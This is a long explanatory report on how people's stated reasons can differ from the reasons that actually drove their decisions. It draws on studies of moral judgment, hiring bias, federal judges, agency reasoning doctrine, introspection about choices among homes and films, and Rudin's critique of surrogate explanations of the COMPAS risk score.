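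The fear of inbreeding may even have produced her verdict originally, since people can keep a belief after losing the reason that led them to it. In a 1980 experiment by Craig Anderson, Mark Lepper and Lee Ross, people read cases suggesting either that risk-takers make better firefighters or that they make worse ones. The researchers then told them that the evidence was worthless, but their opinions changed little.

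The interviews therefore give no grounds for saying that the verdicts lacked reasons, but they do show that people's first explanation often leaves out other support for the verdict. Unlike the shoppers who praised identical stockings, the dumbfounded students admitted that they couldn't explain their verdicts. They weren't rationalising, because they made no claim about what had produced those verdicts.

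### Reasons for other people

In *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that we use reasons mainly to justify ourselves to other people and to persuade them, and that giving a reason can also commit us to acting on it later. They agree with Haidt that the reasons we give seldom produced our judgments. But they think that reasoning works well when people argue with each other, and that it looks defective mostly because psychologists have studied people reasoning alone.

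Their theory predicts that people will be lenient with their own reasons. Someone who wants to persuade a listener needs points for their own side and gains little by looking for objections. Perfecting the argument in advance would also waste effort, because the listener may accept the first version, and if not, the listener's objection will show what needs fixing. This would explain why students brought up inbreeding even though the story had already mentioned contraception.

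Listeners have different interests. If they accept a bad argument they may be misled, and if they reject a good one they lose something useful. Mercier and Sperber therefore expect people to examine other people's reasons more strictly than their own, but also to recognise the good ones. Mercier and Sperber are more optimistic than Haidt, who thinks moral arguments rarely persuade anyone.

Emmanuel Trouche and colleagues, including Mercier, and Johansson and Hall from the photograph experiments, tested the prediction in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016). They gave people short logic problems. For example, participants were told that a shop sells apples among other fruit and that none of the apples are organic, and were asked what follows for certain about the fruit. The correct answer is that some of it is not organic. Participants chose an answer and wrote an argument for it.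 Later they saw what were supposedly other people's answers and arguments, and could change their minds. For one problem, the researchers presented the participant's own answer and argument as somebody else's, and a different answer as the participant's own.

Some people noticed that the argument was their own. Among those who did not, 56% in one experiment and 58% in another rejected it. They were more likely to reject it if their original answer had been wrong, so they were not just dismissing every argument they thought was someone else's. A wish to defend the answer they now believed was theirs may explain some of the rejections, but it doesn't easily explain why they rejected bad arguments more often than good ones.

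Logic problems have correct answers, and participants had no personal stake in whether the fruit was organic. A listener who shares the speaker's disgust at the siblings has much less incentive to look for flaws in the argument. Mercier and Sperber expect the same of any group that already agrees, because nobody in it has a reason to object.

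## Hiring decisions and court judgments with respectable reasons attached

Most jobs call for several qualities and almost every applicant is weak in at least one, so an employer who rejects someone because of their sex or race can usually point to a real weakness. The letter may say "we were looking for more experience", and the applicant may indeed have little, so they may find no flaw in the reason however hard they look. To show that inexperience was not the real reason, someone has to find out whether the employer would have overlooked it in another person.

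### Criteria that move to fit the candidate

*Casuistry and Social Category Bias* (Norton, Vandello and Darley, 2004) reports six studies of how people choose between candidates of different genders or races for jobs and college places. In one, male students chose between two applicants to a construction company, one with more education and the other with more experience. The researchers varied which applicant was a woman. Across the studies, participants justified biased choices by inflating the value of their preferred candidate's qualifications, and they looked unbiased to others and to themselves.

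Education and experience are both respectable criteria. A student who says that experience matters most on a building site may be right, and may believe he would have said so whichever candidate had it. The evidence of bias comes from the students as a group, who valued education more when the man had it.

Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen reported a similar result in *Constructed Criteria* (2005). Their participants assessed a male or female applicant for the post of police chief. Some read about a "streetwise" applicant, who was tough and had worked in rough neighbourhoods but had little schooling. Others read about an educated applicant with administrative skills but less experience on the street. Participants saw the same strengths in male and female applicants, but they considered a credential more important for the job when a man had it, and did not do the same for women.

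In a further experiment, participants who committed to hiring criteria before learning the applicant's sex did not discriminate. Having a good reason available seems to have helped permit the choice of the man, even though that reason was not why people preferred him. If people had simply picked the man and then looked for an excuse, fixing the criteria early should have changed only the excuse.

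However, the police-chief result did not replicate. The original samples were small. In a much larger repeat published in 2020, male evaluators favoured the woman by about 0.13 standard deviations, while female evaluators showed almost no overall preference. Of 194 scientists who forecast the outcome, 184 expected the men to discriminate against the woman. Participants who considered themselves especially objective tended to choose criteria that suited female applicants, the reverse of the 2005 finding.

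Attitudes may have changed in 15 years, or participants may have guessed what the experiment was about. Those who had taken part in similar studies were more likely to favour the woman, and so were those who strongly rejected sexist beliefs. Men became less inclined to favour the woman after a blow to their self-image, which gives the original theory some support. But the experiment is no longer good evidence that evaluators adjust the criteria for a police chief to favour men.

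There is better evidence that committing to a criterion in advance makes a difference. In a 2019 experiment by Charles Ebersole, people read about studies comparing day care with home care. One assigned children at random and another matched them statistically. People tended to find fault with the method of whichever study contradicted their beliefs, unless they had said beforehand which method they considered more valid.

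Many of these participants used day care, or expected to, although they believed that home care was better for children. A reanalysis found that their beliefs predicted how they judged the methods, but their hopes did not. An earlier, smaller study had found the opposite. So people can change their criteria without wishing to reach a comfortable conclusion. It may even be sensible to doubt a method that gives a surprising answer, as most people would doubt a thermometer that read 60°C in their living room. But someone who then says "I rejected the study because it used matching" omits part of the reason, which is that the result surprised them.

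### Thirty-two judges and two generals

Judges must give reasons for their decisions and have years of training in doing so. *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016) tested whether those reasons match what influences their decisions. The researchers asked 32 US federal judges to spend just under an hour on an appeal adapted from a real case at the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia.

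The defendant was a general who had supplied an armed group in Bosnia while knowing it was committing atrocities. A lower court had convicted him of aiding and abetting war crimes. Both sides agreed on the facts, and the appeal depended on whether the law requires that help be "specifically directed" at the crimes. If the law did require this, the judges had to acquit.

The researchers randomly varied the precedent judges received and the description of the general. Some judges received an earlier decision that mentioned specific direction as a requirement, and others received one that rejected it. Neither decision settled the case. The general was either a Croat who expressed deep regret and later helped lead a reconciliation commission, or a Serb who chaired a nationalist party and regretted only that "too few of Serbia's enemies died". Remorse can affect a sentence, but it has no bearing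 on whether someone committed the crime.

The *Online Appendix* to the paper prints every judge's decision and reasons. The table counts how many judges upheld the conviction.

| | Precedent favouring the defence | Precedent favouring the prosecution | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regretful Croat | 3 of 6 | 4 of 11 | 7 of 17 (41%) |
| Unrepentant Serb | 6 of 8 | 7 of 7 | 13 of 15 (87%) |
| Total | 9 of 14 (64%) | 11 of 18 (61%) | 20 of 32 |

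The precedent had no detectable effect, although law professors had predicted that it would matter more than the defendant. Conviction rates for the two generals differed by 45 percentage points, a gap that Spamann and Klöhn calculate would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Three judges appear to have pressed the wrong button, since they voted to acquit but wrote reasons for convicting. Correcting their votes narrows the gap to about 40 points.

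The judges' written reasons show almost no sign of this. Twenty judges discussed the precedent, and most of the others wrote about the statute, the evidence or the dangers of a broad or narrow rule. Only one mentioned the general's remorse, in passing, while upholding the Croat's conviction.

The judges' use of precedent shows that a judge could have competently defended either result. When the precedent favoured the prosecution, all five judges who discussed it in the Serb's case followed it. In the Croat's case, three followed it and three did not. One of the judges who did not follow it pointed out that the defendant in the earlier case had commanded the unit and been at the scene. When the precedent favoured the defence, five of the six judges who discussed it in the Serb's case declined to follow it. One called the relevant passage "dicta", meaning remarks that were unnecessary to a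 court's decision and do not bind later courts. These are ordinary legal arguments, and the briefs had supplied most of them. The numbers are too small to prove that judges read precedents differently for different defendants.

Of the 15 judges who had the Serb, 13 upheld the conviction. About six would have done so at the rate of the judges who had the Croat. The choice of defendant therefore probably changed about seven verdicts, though nobody could identify them by reading the judges' reasons. The experiment also cannot show which difference between the two cases was responsible, because the Croat had both expressed regret and worked with NATO, and only the Serb's prosecutors asked the court to make "a strong statement".

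### How well the result travels

The gap between the two defendants was much smaller when judges elsewhere decided the same case. *Are there Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging* (Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues, 2020) reports on 299 judges in seven countries, including 29 from the American experiment. Across all 299, the gap was nine points, which could be chance (p = 0.06). Since the American gap was so wide, the gap among the other 270 judges was probably nearer five points.

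Precedent still seemed to matter little. Some judges outside the United States received a disguised version of the tribunal's actual ruling on exactly these facts, which required an acquittal. They upheld the conviction only six percentage points less often than judges who received a ruling the other way. Among judges who mentioned the precedent in their reasons, the difference was 11 points. Either difference could be due to chance, but the margin of error also allows for a considerably larger effect, so it would be rash to conclude that precedent does nothing.

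Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges a more familiar dispute about a car accident. The preregistered study found no evidence that sympathy for a party affected the decisions, and at best weak evidence that the law did. The 45-point gap is therefore a poor guide to how often a defendant's character sways American judges. The gap may have been partly due to chance, or the war crimes case may have stirred unusually strong feelings.

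Judges can also leave out a legal consideration that did influence them. In *Precedent and Chinese Judges*, Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2019) ran an experiment with judges in China, where the rules forbid citing earlier decisions as the basis for a judgment. Most of these judges had said in surveys that precedent played at most a marginal role in their work, but according to Spamann and colleagues, it did affect their decisions in the experiment. In both China and the United States, the written reasons followed the conventions of the court, under which American judges are supposed to discuss precedent and Chinese judges are not, whether or not it affected the decision.

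Liu and Li (2019) studied improper influence in another experiment with Chinese judges. *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions* first confirmed that legally irrelevant facts could sway the judges, then showed that judges may use a range of legal techniques to justify the biased result. This is rationalisation in the sense used here, provided that the techniques did not themselves produce the result. But a judge's dislike of a defendant may work as Professor Moody's moods did, by making the case against the defendant seem more convincing.

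*A Theory of Judicial Candor* distinguishes judges' narrow duty not to assert what they believe is false or misleading from a broader duty that may also require them to disclose psychological influences on their reasoning. A judge who does not know that the general's remorse affected the verdict can fully satisfy the narrow duty. The broader duty would not help much either, because the judge cannot disclose an unnoticed influence.

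Requiring reasons may still make decisions better. Liu (2018), in *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, gave Chinese judges information that created negative feelings towards a defendant. The information had significantly less effect on judges who had to write their reasons before deciding than on those who decided straight away. Making judges pause to think helped in a similar way, so the benefit may come more from the extra time than from the writing. When judges delegated the writing, as many do to law clerks, their biases grew stronger. A clerk who starts from a fixed result has no chance to find that the reasons support a different one.

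### Seventy defensible letters

Suppose a firm wants people with both a good degree and long experience, and 100 men and 100 women apply. In each group, 50 people have a good degree but little experience, and the other 50 have long experience but no degree. In every rejection letter, the firm names the quality that the applicant lacks.

| Applicants | Reason in the rejection letter | Men rejected | Women rejected |
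|---|---|---|---|
| Good degree, little experience | "We need more experience" | 20 of 50 | 35 of 50 |
| Long experience, no degree | "We need a stronger education" | 20 of 50 | 35 of 50 |
| All | | 40 of 100 | 70 of 100 |

The firm made offers to 30 of the 50 men with little experience but to only 15 of the 50 women. Lack of experience alone cannot explain that difference, because both groups lacked it. A rejected woman cannot show this by disputing the reason in her letter, because she does lack experience, the job does require it, and the firm rejected 20 men for the same reason.

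If the men and women were otherwise alike, at least 30 of the 70 rejected women would have received an offer had they been men. As with the shoppers, the comparison cannot show which ones.

The firm could reply that the applicants were not otherwise alike, because the men had better references. Researchers can avoid this dispute by inventing the applicants. In a study published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers in Boston and Chicago about 5,000 fictitious résumés, with names assigned at random. Those with typically white names received about 50% more calls than those with typically Black names. The two groups of résumés were equally good on average, so quality could not account for the difference.

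With real applicants, investigators have to decide which differences to allow for, and a biased employer may have created some of them. If interviewers give women lower marks for "leadership", a comparison of men and women with equal marks will make the firm look fairer than it is. The method also needs many similar decisions, so it won't work for a firm that appoints one director every ten years. Zachary Lipton has used hiring and admissions as a warning about explanations of AI models, and later researchers built LaundryML, a tool that finds explanations that hide a model's bias.

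### The American rule against late reasons

Government agencies often make decisions that have no close parallel, so courts cannot compare hundreds of cases. Courts in the United States rely partly on when an agency gave its reasons. They judge a decision by the grounds the agency gave when it acted, and refuse to uphold it on a justification first offered in litigation.

The rule comes from *SEC v. Chenery* (1943). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, had stopped a company's managers from benefiting from shares they had bought during its reorganisation. The SEC said it was applying principles that courts had already established. The Supreme Court found that those principles did not support the order, and refused to uphold it on grounds the SEC had not relied on.

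In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents* (2020), the Court applied the rule to the decision to end DACA, a programme that protected people who had come to the country illegally as children. The department said in 2017 that it was ending the programme because it was unlawful. Nine months later, with lawsuits under way, a new secretary added policy reasons. The Court refused to consider these. It said the department could explain its original reasons more fully or make a new decision, but could not defend the old decision with new reasons. Justice Brett Kavanaugh objected that the rule was meant to stop lawyers from inventing reasons in court, and that these reasons came from the head of the department.

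In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the suspect reason accompanied the decision from the start. Wilbur Ross, the commerce secretary, had decided to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census, saying that the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. Internal documents showed that Ross had wanted the question from early in his tenure, and that his staff had looked for another department to request it. The Court accepted that asking the question could be a reasonable choice on the evidence, but sent the decision back because the stated reason appeared "contrived".

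In this report's terms, the Court found an adequate justifying reason but concluded that it was not the operative one. It relied on a record of what officials did before they announced the decision. Few employers or judges leave such a record. Justice Clarence Thomas objected that the Court had never before struck down an agency's action solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate explanation.

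The *Chenery* rule alone would not have excluded Ross's explanation. It excludes reasons given after the decision, which gives agencies an incentive to think their reasons through before they act. But it does not exclude a false reason that officials record in time, and it may exclude a true one that they failed to record. It also does not prevent an agency from reaching the same result again. After losing in 1943, the SEC reconsidered the managers' shares and made essentially the same order, this time justifying it by its own experience and the statute. The Supreme Court upheld that order in 1947.

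## Homes and films: choices people can explain accurately

When people make the same kind of choice many times, their choices show what matters to them. Someone who keeps giving up floor space for a better kitchen cares about kitchens, whatever they say. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) tested how well people know what drives their choices. They asked people to choose between homes or films, worked out from the choices what had mattered to each person, and compared this with the person's own account. The accounts were often accurate, and more accurate than those of strangers who had seen every choice.

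### Working out a method from the choices

Each participant made 100 choices between two options, with a table showing how each option scored on nine attributes. For homes, these included size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In the standard theory of such choices, a person gives each attribute a weight, multiplies it by the home's score on that attribute, adds up the results and picks the home with the higher total.

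Many people take shortcuts. They may base their choice on a single attribute, or ignore some attributes and treat the rest as equally important. They may also look only at which home is better on each attribute and ignore by how much. People can use or skip this last shortcut with graded weights, equal weights or a single attribute, so there are six possible methods.

Suppose Anna sees homes scored out of ten for size, kitchen and quiet. She may give these weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, or she may look only at size.

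| Pair | Home A (size, kitchen, quiet) | Home B (size, kitchen, quiet) | Weighted totals | Choice if she weighs everything | Choice on size alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9, 4, 5 | 3, 6, 5 | A 6.7, B 4.3 | A | A |
| 2 | 8, 2, 6 | 4, 5, 4 | A 5.8, B 4.3 | A | A |
| 3 | 6, 1, 2 | 5, 9, 8 | A 3.7, B 6.8 | B | A |

If Anna chooses home A in the first two pairs, "I weighed everything up" and "I just went for the bigger one" both fit what she did. In the third pair, home A is slightly bigger but has a terrible kitchen and a lot of noise, so weighing everything up and going for the bigger one would lead to different choices.

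One choice isn't enough to show which method a person used, because people sometimes make mistakes. The model assumes that a person usually picks the option with the higher total, and does so more reliably when the totals are further apart. The probability of picking B is 1 / (1 + e^(−β(V_B − V_A))), where V_A and V_B are the totals and β measures how consistently the person follows them. If β is 1, Anna would take B in the third pair 96% of the time if she weighed everything and 27% of the time if she looked only at size, so choosing B is about three and a half times as likely under the first method. But someone who counted the attributes on which each home was better would also choose B, so it takes many pairs to tell all six methods apart.

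Morris and colleagues compared how well the six methods fit each person's 100 choices. A method with nine adjustable weights can fit almost any set of choices, so their calculation penalised methods for flexibility. They also tested the procedure on simulated choosers whose methods they had set. The procedure identified the right shortcuts for more than 80% of them and recovered their weights almost perfectly.

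Because the attributes varied from pair to pair, a fitted weight measures how much an attribute changed one person's choices. This is close to an operative reason, and the stocking survey could not provide such a measure for any individual shopper. But the weights describe a policy over 100 choices, so they would not show whether the kitchen decided Anna's 47th choice.

After choosing, participants rated how much they had cared about each attribute, on a scale from "Didn't care about it at all" to "It completely determined my choices". They also read a description of each shortcut and marked how well it matched what they had done.

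### Accurate on average, with a wide spread

The table gives the average correlation between the weights people reported and the weights that best fitted the choices. The last two rows are for observers, who reported on somebody else's choices.

| Study | Participants analysed | Average correlation for weights | Reported the best-fitting method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A: homes, same pairs for everyone | 237 | 0.80 | 35% |
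| 1B: homes, different pairs for each person | 251 | 0.86 | 36% |
| 2: films | 235 | 0.57 | 47% |
| 3A: observers of study 1A | 212 | about 0.63 | Fewer than in 1A |
| 3B: observers of study 2 | 209 | about 0.32 | Fewer than in 2 |

About half of the participants choosing homes, and 15% of those choosing films, used only one attribute, so they could get a perfect correlation just by naming it. Excluding these participants lowers the averages for studies 1A, 1B and 2 only slightly, to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. People might also score well just by knowing which attributes they had ignored, but the correlations were still 0.71, 0.80 and 0.42 when Morris and colleagues looked only at each person's three most important attributes.

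People were less accurate about their method. They did much better than guessing, which would be right one time in six, but more than half got at least one shortcut wrong. Some of these mismatches may come from errors in the model. Even so, people seem to know which factors mattered to them better than they know how they combined those factors.

For these choices, at least, many people could report their weights. A defender of Nisbett and Wilson could reply that weights are evaluations, which the 1977 paper counted as mental content that people can know. But a weight describes how a stimulus affected a choice, and the paper held that people often cannot report this.

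Individual accuracy varied widely around the averages, from almost perfect to worse than chance. Part of this variation is noise, because there were only nine attributes per person. The researchers looked for traits that might explain the rest, including reasoning ability, attention, experience with such choices and scores on questionnaires about self-insight. None reliably predicted accuracy, so a person's belief that they know themselves well is a poor guide to whether they do. The results also come from fairly careful participants, because the researchers recruited 300 people for each study and excluded those who rushed, misunderstood the questions or gave incoherent answers.

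In a further study, 147 decision scientists read a description of the experiment with homes and predicted the results. Their average prediction for the weights was a correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and nobody predicted more. Senior faculty were the most pessimistic, with an average of 0.32. But the scientists predicted on average that 36% of people would report the right method, which was almost exactly correct.

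### Strangers who saw every choice

Anna might report her weights accurately just by noticing that she kept choosing big homes, or by assuming that she cares about the same things as most people. To test for this, Morris and colleagues used the comparison with observers that Nisbett and Wilson had proposed.

The observers in the 1977 paper had only a bare description. In the 2025 experiments, each observer saw all 100 pairs that one participant had seen, learned which option that person had chosen in each, and pressed the same button. The observer then answered the same questions about that person's weights and method. The researchers paid only the observers for accuracy, so any difference in motivation should have favoured the observers.

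The observers did fairly well with homes, so an outsider can work out much of what people say about such choices. But the people who had made the choices did better, and much better for films. They were also 24% to 35% more likely than observers to report the right method.

This advantage could come from observing the decision or from older knowledge. Anna may have known for years that she hates small homes. Morris and colleagues think older knowledge is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because people with more experience of such choices were no more accurate, and observers did no better when they resembled the chooser demographically. The second check is rather weak, since two women of the same age and race can easily have different tastes in kitchens. The researchers suggest a more demanding test, which would alter people's choices with a subtle visual cue and check whether they can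 report the change.

The observers' result is compatible with Carruthers's theory that people interpret themselves. It is harder to reconcile with Chater's view that people improvise their explanations, because an improvised answer should not match 100 earlier choices better than a paid observer's answer does. If the question is only whether Anna's stated reason actually guided her choices, it matters little whether she noticed while choosing that she mostly cared about size or had known it since her last move.

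### Why they did better than the shoppers

The table showed participants every attribute, and the questions afterwards covered the same attributes. Nobody asked whether a home's position on the screen had affected their choice. The researchers randomised the order of the homes and excluded anyone who had chosen the left or the right option in more than 80% of pairs. That is a sensible way to remove careless clicking, but it would also have removed the people most like the shoppers who favoured the right-most stockings. The two findings are compatible, because a person can know how much they cared about size without knowing that position affected them.

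In *Are people aware of biases in their judgment and decision-making?*, Morris, Perlmutter and colleagues (2025) tested 727 people on 11 well-known biases, which people would be less likely to offer as reasons. One was the halo effect, in which a general impression of someone affects judgments of their particular qualities, as the teacher's manner affected judgments of his accent. The correlations between how much people said each bias had affected them and how much it actually had were between 0.3 and 0.45. This suggests some awareness, though people could have given the same answers by applying a theory about which biases are strong.

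The homes also differed from each other, whereas the stockings were identical. The accurate reports about homes and films support Antony's (2014) objection that studies like the stocking survey tested people who had no reason for their choice. *People confabulate with high confidence when their decisions are supported by weak internal variables* (2021) also supports this objection, and offers a way to reconcile choice blindness with the evidence that people have reasonable access to what drives their decisions. If people confabulate mainly when little favours either option, they should do so more when choosing between two faces they like almost equally than when choosing between a large home and a small one.

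Repetition may have helped too. The shoppers chose once, while these participants made 100 choices, waited at least seven seconds before each, and were told to pay attention to how they were choosing. Anyone facing 100 tables of numbers has good reason to adopt a simple rule, which is easy to report. Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*, make this criticism of older studies that required more than 100 judgments. In their own first study, 239 people made only 14 choices, each among three homes with six attributes, then did the same with new homes a day or two later.

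The correlations between stated and fitted weights averaged about 0.5. This figure is not directly comparable with the 0.80 above, because Cash and Oppenheimer calculated it across people for each attribute rather than across attributes for each person. Their predictions of new choices are easier to interpret:

| Weights from the first session | Choices predicted in the first session | Choices predicted in the second session |
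|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the person's choices | 92.9% | 83.6% |
| Stated by the person | 82.5% | 81.5% |

Guessing would be right a third of the time. The fitted weights had a built-in advantage in the first session, since they came from those very choices. With new homes, people's own statements predicted their choices almost as well. Both predictions also used information from people's choices about which levels of an attribute they preferred, so the stated weights did not do all the work. Still, people evidently do not need 100 rounds of practice to say something useful about their priorities. (*Worth the Weight* later gave this task to language models as well as people.)

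Stated weights were also much more stable than fitted ones, with an average correlation between sessions of 0.76, against 0.47 for fitted weights. Cash and Oppenheimer think people applied their preferences inconsistently. If so, people asked about today's choices may partly be describing what they generally care about. Their answers would usually be close to the truth, but would not reflect a day when they chose differently than usual.

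The form of the questions also helped. These participants rated a list of attributes and were given a description of each shortcut to recognise, whereas the shoppers had to come up with a reason themselves. The participants therefore could not credit an attribute that wasn't there, as the shoppers had. Morris and colleagues also asked people to explain their choices in their own words, but their article does not analyse those answers. Those answers would be a better guide to what people say when a friend asks why they took the flat.

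The researchers acknowledge that real choices rarely come in tables, and that people may be less aware of attributes nobody has listed for them. Their models also assume that each person used the same weights and method throughout. If not, the models probably make people look less accurate than they were. The researchers expect explanations to be less accurate for choices about other people, where someone may not want to know about a bias or admit to it. The method could be extended to such cases. For example, a recruiter could choose between 100 pairs of invented applicants, and researchers could fit a weight for the applicant's sex as they did for the size of a home.

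### How much people expect to know

In *Awareness of Unawareness*, Kozuch and Nichols (2011) asked 32 students whether someone paying close attention to their thoughts could do things like decide to go outside without knowing why. The students tended to agree that this was possible (an average of 5.3 on a scale from 1 to 7), although psychologists often present the limits of introspection as contrary to common sense. The students were undecided about whether someone could do so without knowing *that* they were deciding (4.1).

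People expect to know a good deal about how they make decisions, but they don't assume they have full access to their minds. Another 99 students mostly agreed that they could usually see what led them to a decision if they paid attention (5.5). They were less confident that they could see what led to an urge (4.7).

Kozuch and Nichols also described two of the experiments in the 1977 paper to students, without revealing what the original participants had said about their behaviour. The students correctly expected that people would not realise that "ocean-moon" had made them think of Tide. But they expected the volunteers in the electric shock experiment to know that they had blamed the pill for their symptoms, although few had said so. Kozuch and Nichols consider this their most direct evidence that people overestimate their access to their decisions. This evidence depends on the volunteers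 having blamed the pill, which Smith and Miller doubted. Kozuch and Nichols also excluded half of the students from the analysis because they failed a comprehension test.

In a further experiment, 98 people recruited online read about players who shared more money when either a webcam or a drawing of an eye was at the top of their screen. These readers tended to think the players would be aware of the webcam's influence but not the drawing's. People apparently expect someone to be aware of an influence when it would make sense as a reason. This expectation could make rationalisations easy to believe, since they also make sense as reasons.

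Kozuch and Nichols explain the overconfidence by comparing the mind to a zip or a flush toilet. In experiments by Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, people thought they understood such devices, but rated their understanding lower after having to explain in detail how they worked. Their ratings did not drop in this way for procedures such as baking cookies. Seeing a device's parts can make people feel that they understand how it works, and decisions seem to have visible parts too, in the form of thoughts and intentions. It is also hard to tell when an explanation of a decision is complete, or to find out that it was wrong.

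### Whether people can learn to report better

Morris (2025), in *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind*, proposes that people fail to report some mental processes only because their attention is elsewhere. The title refers to an experiment in which people busy with another task failed to notice a gorilla walking through the scene. If Morris is right, training people to attend to their thinking should improve their explanations, as many therapists and meditation teachers assume.

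The evidence so far is limited. Petitmengin's guided interviews helped people detect swapped photographs. In other studies, people reported their implicit attitudes more accurately after being prompted to attend to them, and feedback made people better at judging when their answers to a visual task were right, an improvement that carried over to a memory task. Morris calls such evidence "suggestive at best", partly because training might only make people better at guessing what is going on in their minds.

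Fitted weights would allow a stricter test. For example, researchers could train people in meditation and see whether the weights they report move closer to the weights in their choices. A meditation course is unlikely to teach anyone how much they care about a car's fuel consumption, so an improvement would be hard to explain by better theories. Morris suggests training observers as well. If the people who made the choices improved more than the observers, that would be further evidence that they had learned to notice how they decide.

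## The COMPAS risk score and Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

In the experiments on homes and films, researchers fitted a formula to each person's choices and used it to check the person's own account. Researchers do something similar with software whose workings they cannot see or follow. They collect its outputs for many cases, fit a simpler model, called a surrogate model, to those outputs, and look at which factors the surrogate uses. There is no account from the software to check, so the surrogate serves as the explanation.

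Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues against relying on such explanations for serious decisions in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). Her main example is COMPAS, a score that American courts and parole boards use to predict crime.

### A score with a secret formula

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) rates a defendant's risk of committing another crime from 1 to 10. Its developer, equivant (formerly Northpointe), collects answers to 137 questions, some from the defendant and some from criminal records. *Machine Bias*, a 2016 ProPublica investigation, reported that officials used such scores at every stage from bail to parole and that the company did not disclose its calculations.

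A Wisconsin judge, James Babler, saw the COMPAS scores of Paul Zilly, who had stolen a lawnmower and some tools. Babler rejected a plea deal for a year in county jail and sentenced Zilly to two years in prison. He later cut the sentence by six months, to the 18 months he said he would probably have imposed without COMPAS. The court could not see how the software had calculated the scores.

Rudin thinks COMPAS is a black box because it is secret, not because it is too complicated. The company's guide describes the score for violent crime as a weighted sum of age, age at first arrest, and three subscales covering past violence, past noncompliance, and work and education. People could follow this sum if they knew the weights and how the company builds the subscales.

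Even the number of inputs is in dispute. Rudin writes of more than 130 factors, while equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* says that the risk assessment has only six and that most of the questionnaire is about what help a defendant needs. In *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) acknowledge that the violence score depends on at most 26 of the 137 items. The figures of six and 26 may be compatible, since one input can be a subscale that combines a dozen answers.

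The number of items on a form matters because people enter the answers by hand. If they get 1% of items wrong at random, 73% of forms with 130 items will contain a mistake, but only 23% of forms with 26. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, describe Glenn Rodríguez, who found an error on his COMPAS form after a parole board turned him down. He could not get the decision changed, because without the formula he could not show that the error had affected his score.

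### Three things that can go wrong with a surrogate

Rudin argues that if a surrogate matched the black box perfectly, nobody would need the black box, because they could use the surrogate instead. So if the black box is still needed, its surrogate must sometimes be wrong. Rudin adds that if a surrogate is wrong in a tenth of cases, people cannot trust its explanations, and therefore cannot trust the black box.

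This step is weaker than it seems. Anyone who has both models' answers can see whether they agree about a particular defendant, and can discard the explanation if they don't. An explanation also doesn't have to reproduce the whole model. "You would have got the loan if you had $1,000 less debt" can be true of one applicant without revealing anything about anyone else. Rudin's objections to explanations of this kind are mainly practical, such as that the suggested change may not be the easiest one for that applicant to make.

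Her second step is more damaging. A surrogate may nearly always give the same answer as the black box but base it on different features. The usual measure of agreement, fidelity, cannot detect this:

fidelity = (1/n) × Σᵢ 1[g(xᵢ) = f(xᵢ)]

Here n is the number of people, f(xᵢ) is the black box's output for person i, and g(xᵢ) is the surrogate's. The term 1[…] equals 1 if the two outputs match and 0 otherwise. The formula compares only the outputs, not how either model computed them.

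Suppose a model predicts arrest for anyone with more than three prior arrests and uses no other information. It assesses 50 people from group A and 50 from group B. In group A, 45 people have more than three prior arrests, and in group B, five do. A researcher who cannot see the model fits the surrogate "predict arrest if the person is in group A".

| People | Number | Model, using prior arrests | Surrogate, using group |
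|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, more than three prior arrests | 45 | Arrest | Arrest |
| Group A, three or fewer | 5 | No arrest | Arrest |
| Group B, more than three prior arrests | 5 | Arrest | No arrest |
| Group B, three or fewer | 45 | No arrest | No arrest |

The surrogate and the model agree in 90 of the 100 cases, so fidelity is 90%. Yet the surrogate's explanation is wrong in all 100, because the model never uses group. Discarding the cases where the answers differ would remove ten false explanations and leave the other 90. If everyone in group A had more than three prior arrests and nobody in group B did, fidelity on these people would be 100% and the explanation would still be false. A surrogate can therefore replace the black box only if it matches it on every possible case, not just on the people in the data.

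Changing one fact at a time exposes the mistake. The model's prediction would change if someone in group A had no prior arrests, but not if the same person were in group B with the same record. The researchers who studied choices between homes could avoid always pairing large homes with good kitchens because they decided which homes to show, but researchers who study real defendants cannot choose how the defendants' traits are combined.

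Finally, an explanation may be correct but leave out too much. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most affected a model's answer. Rudin shows a picture of a dog for which the maps supporting "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) compares this to an estate agent who says that a house's price depends on its roof and back yard, but does not say how. A judge who has to combine a score with other information needs more detail than that. COMPAS does not take account of how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this.

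### What ProPublica's regression could show

Rudin thinks that the best-known analysis of COMPAS made the mistake in the example. ProPublica, a news organisation, obtained scores and criminal records from Broward County, Florida. Its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes a regression on 6,172 defendants. The regression used each defendant's race, sex, age, number of prior offences, type of charge, and whether they went on to reoffend to estimate the chance that COMPAS would rate them medium or high risk.

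With these other factors held constant, black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get one of the higher ratings. The published coefficients imply an 18% chance of a higher rating for a white man aged 25 to 45 who had no prior offences, faced a felony charge and did not reoffend, and a 26% chance for a black man with the same details.

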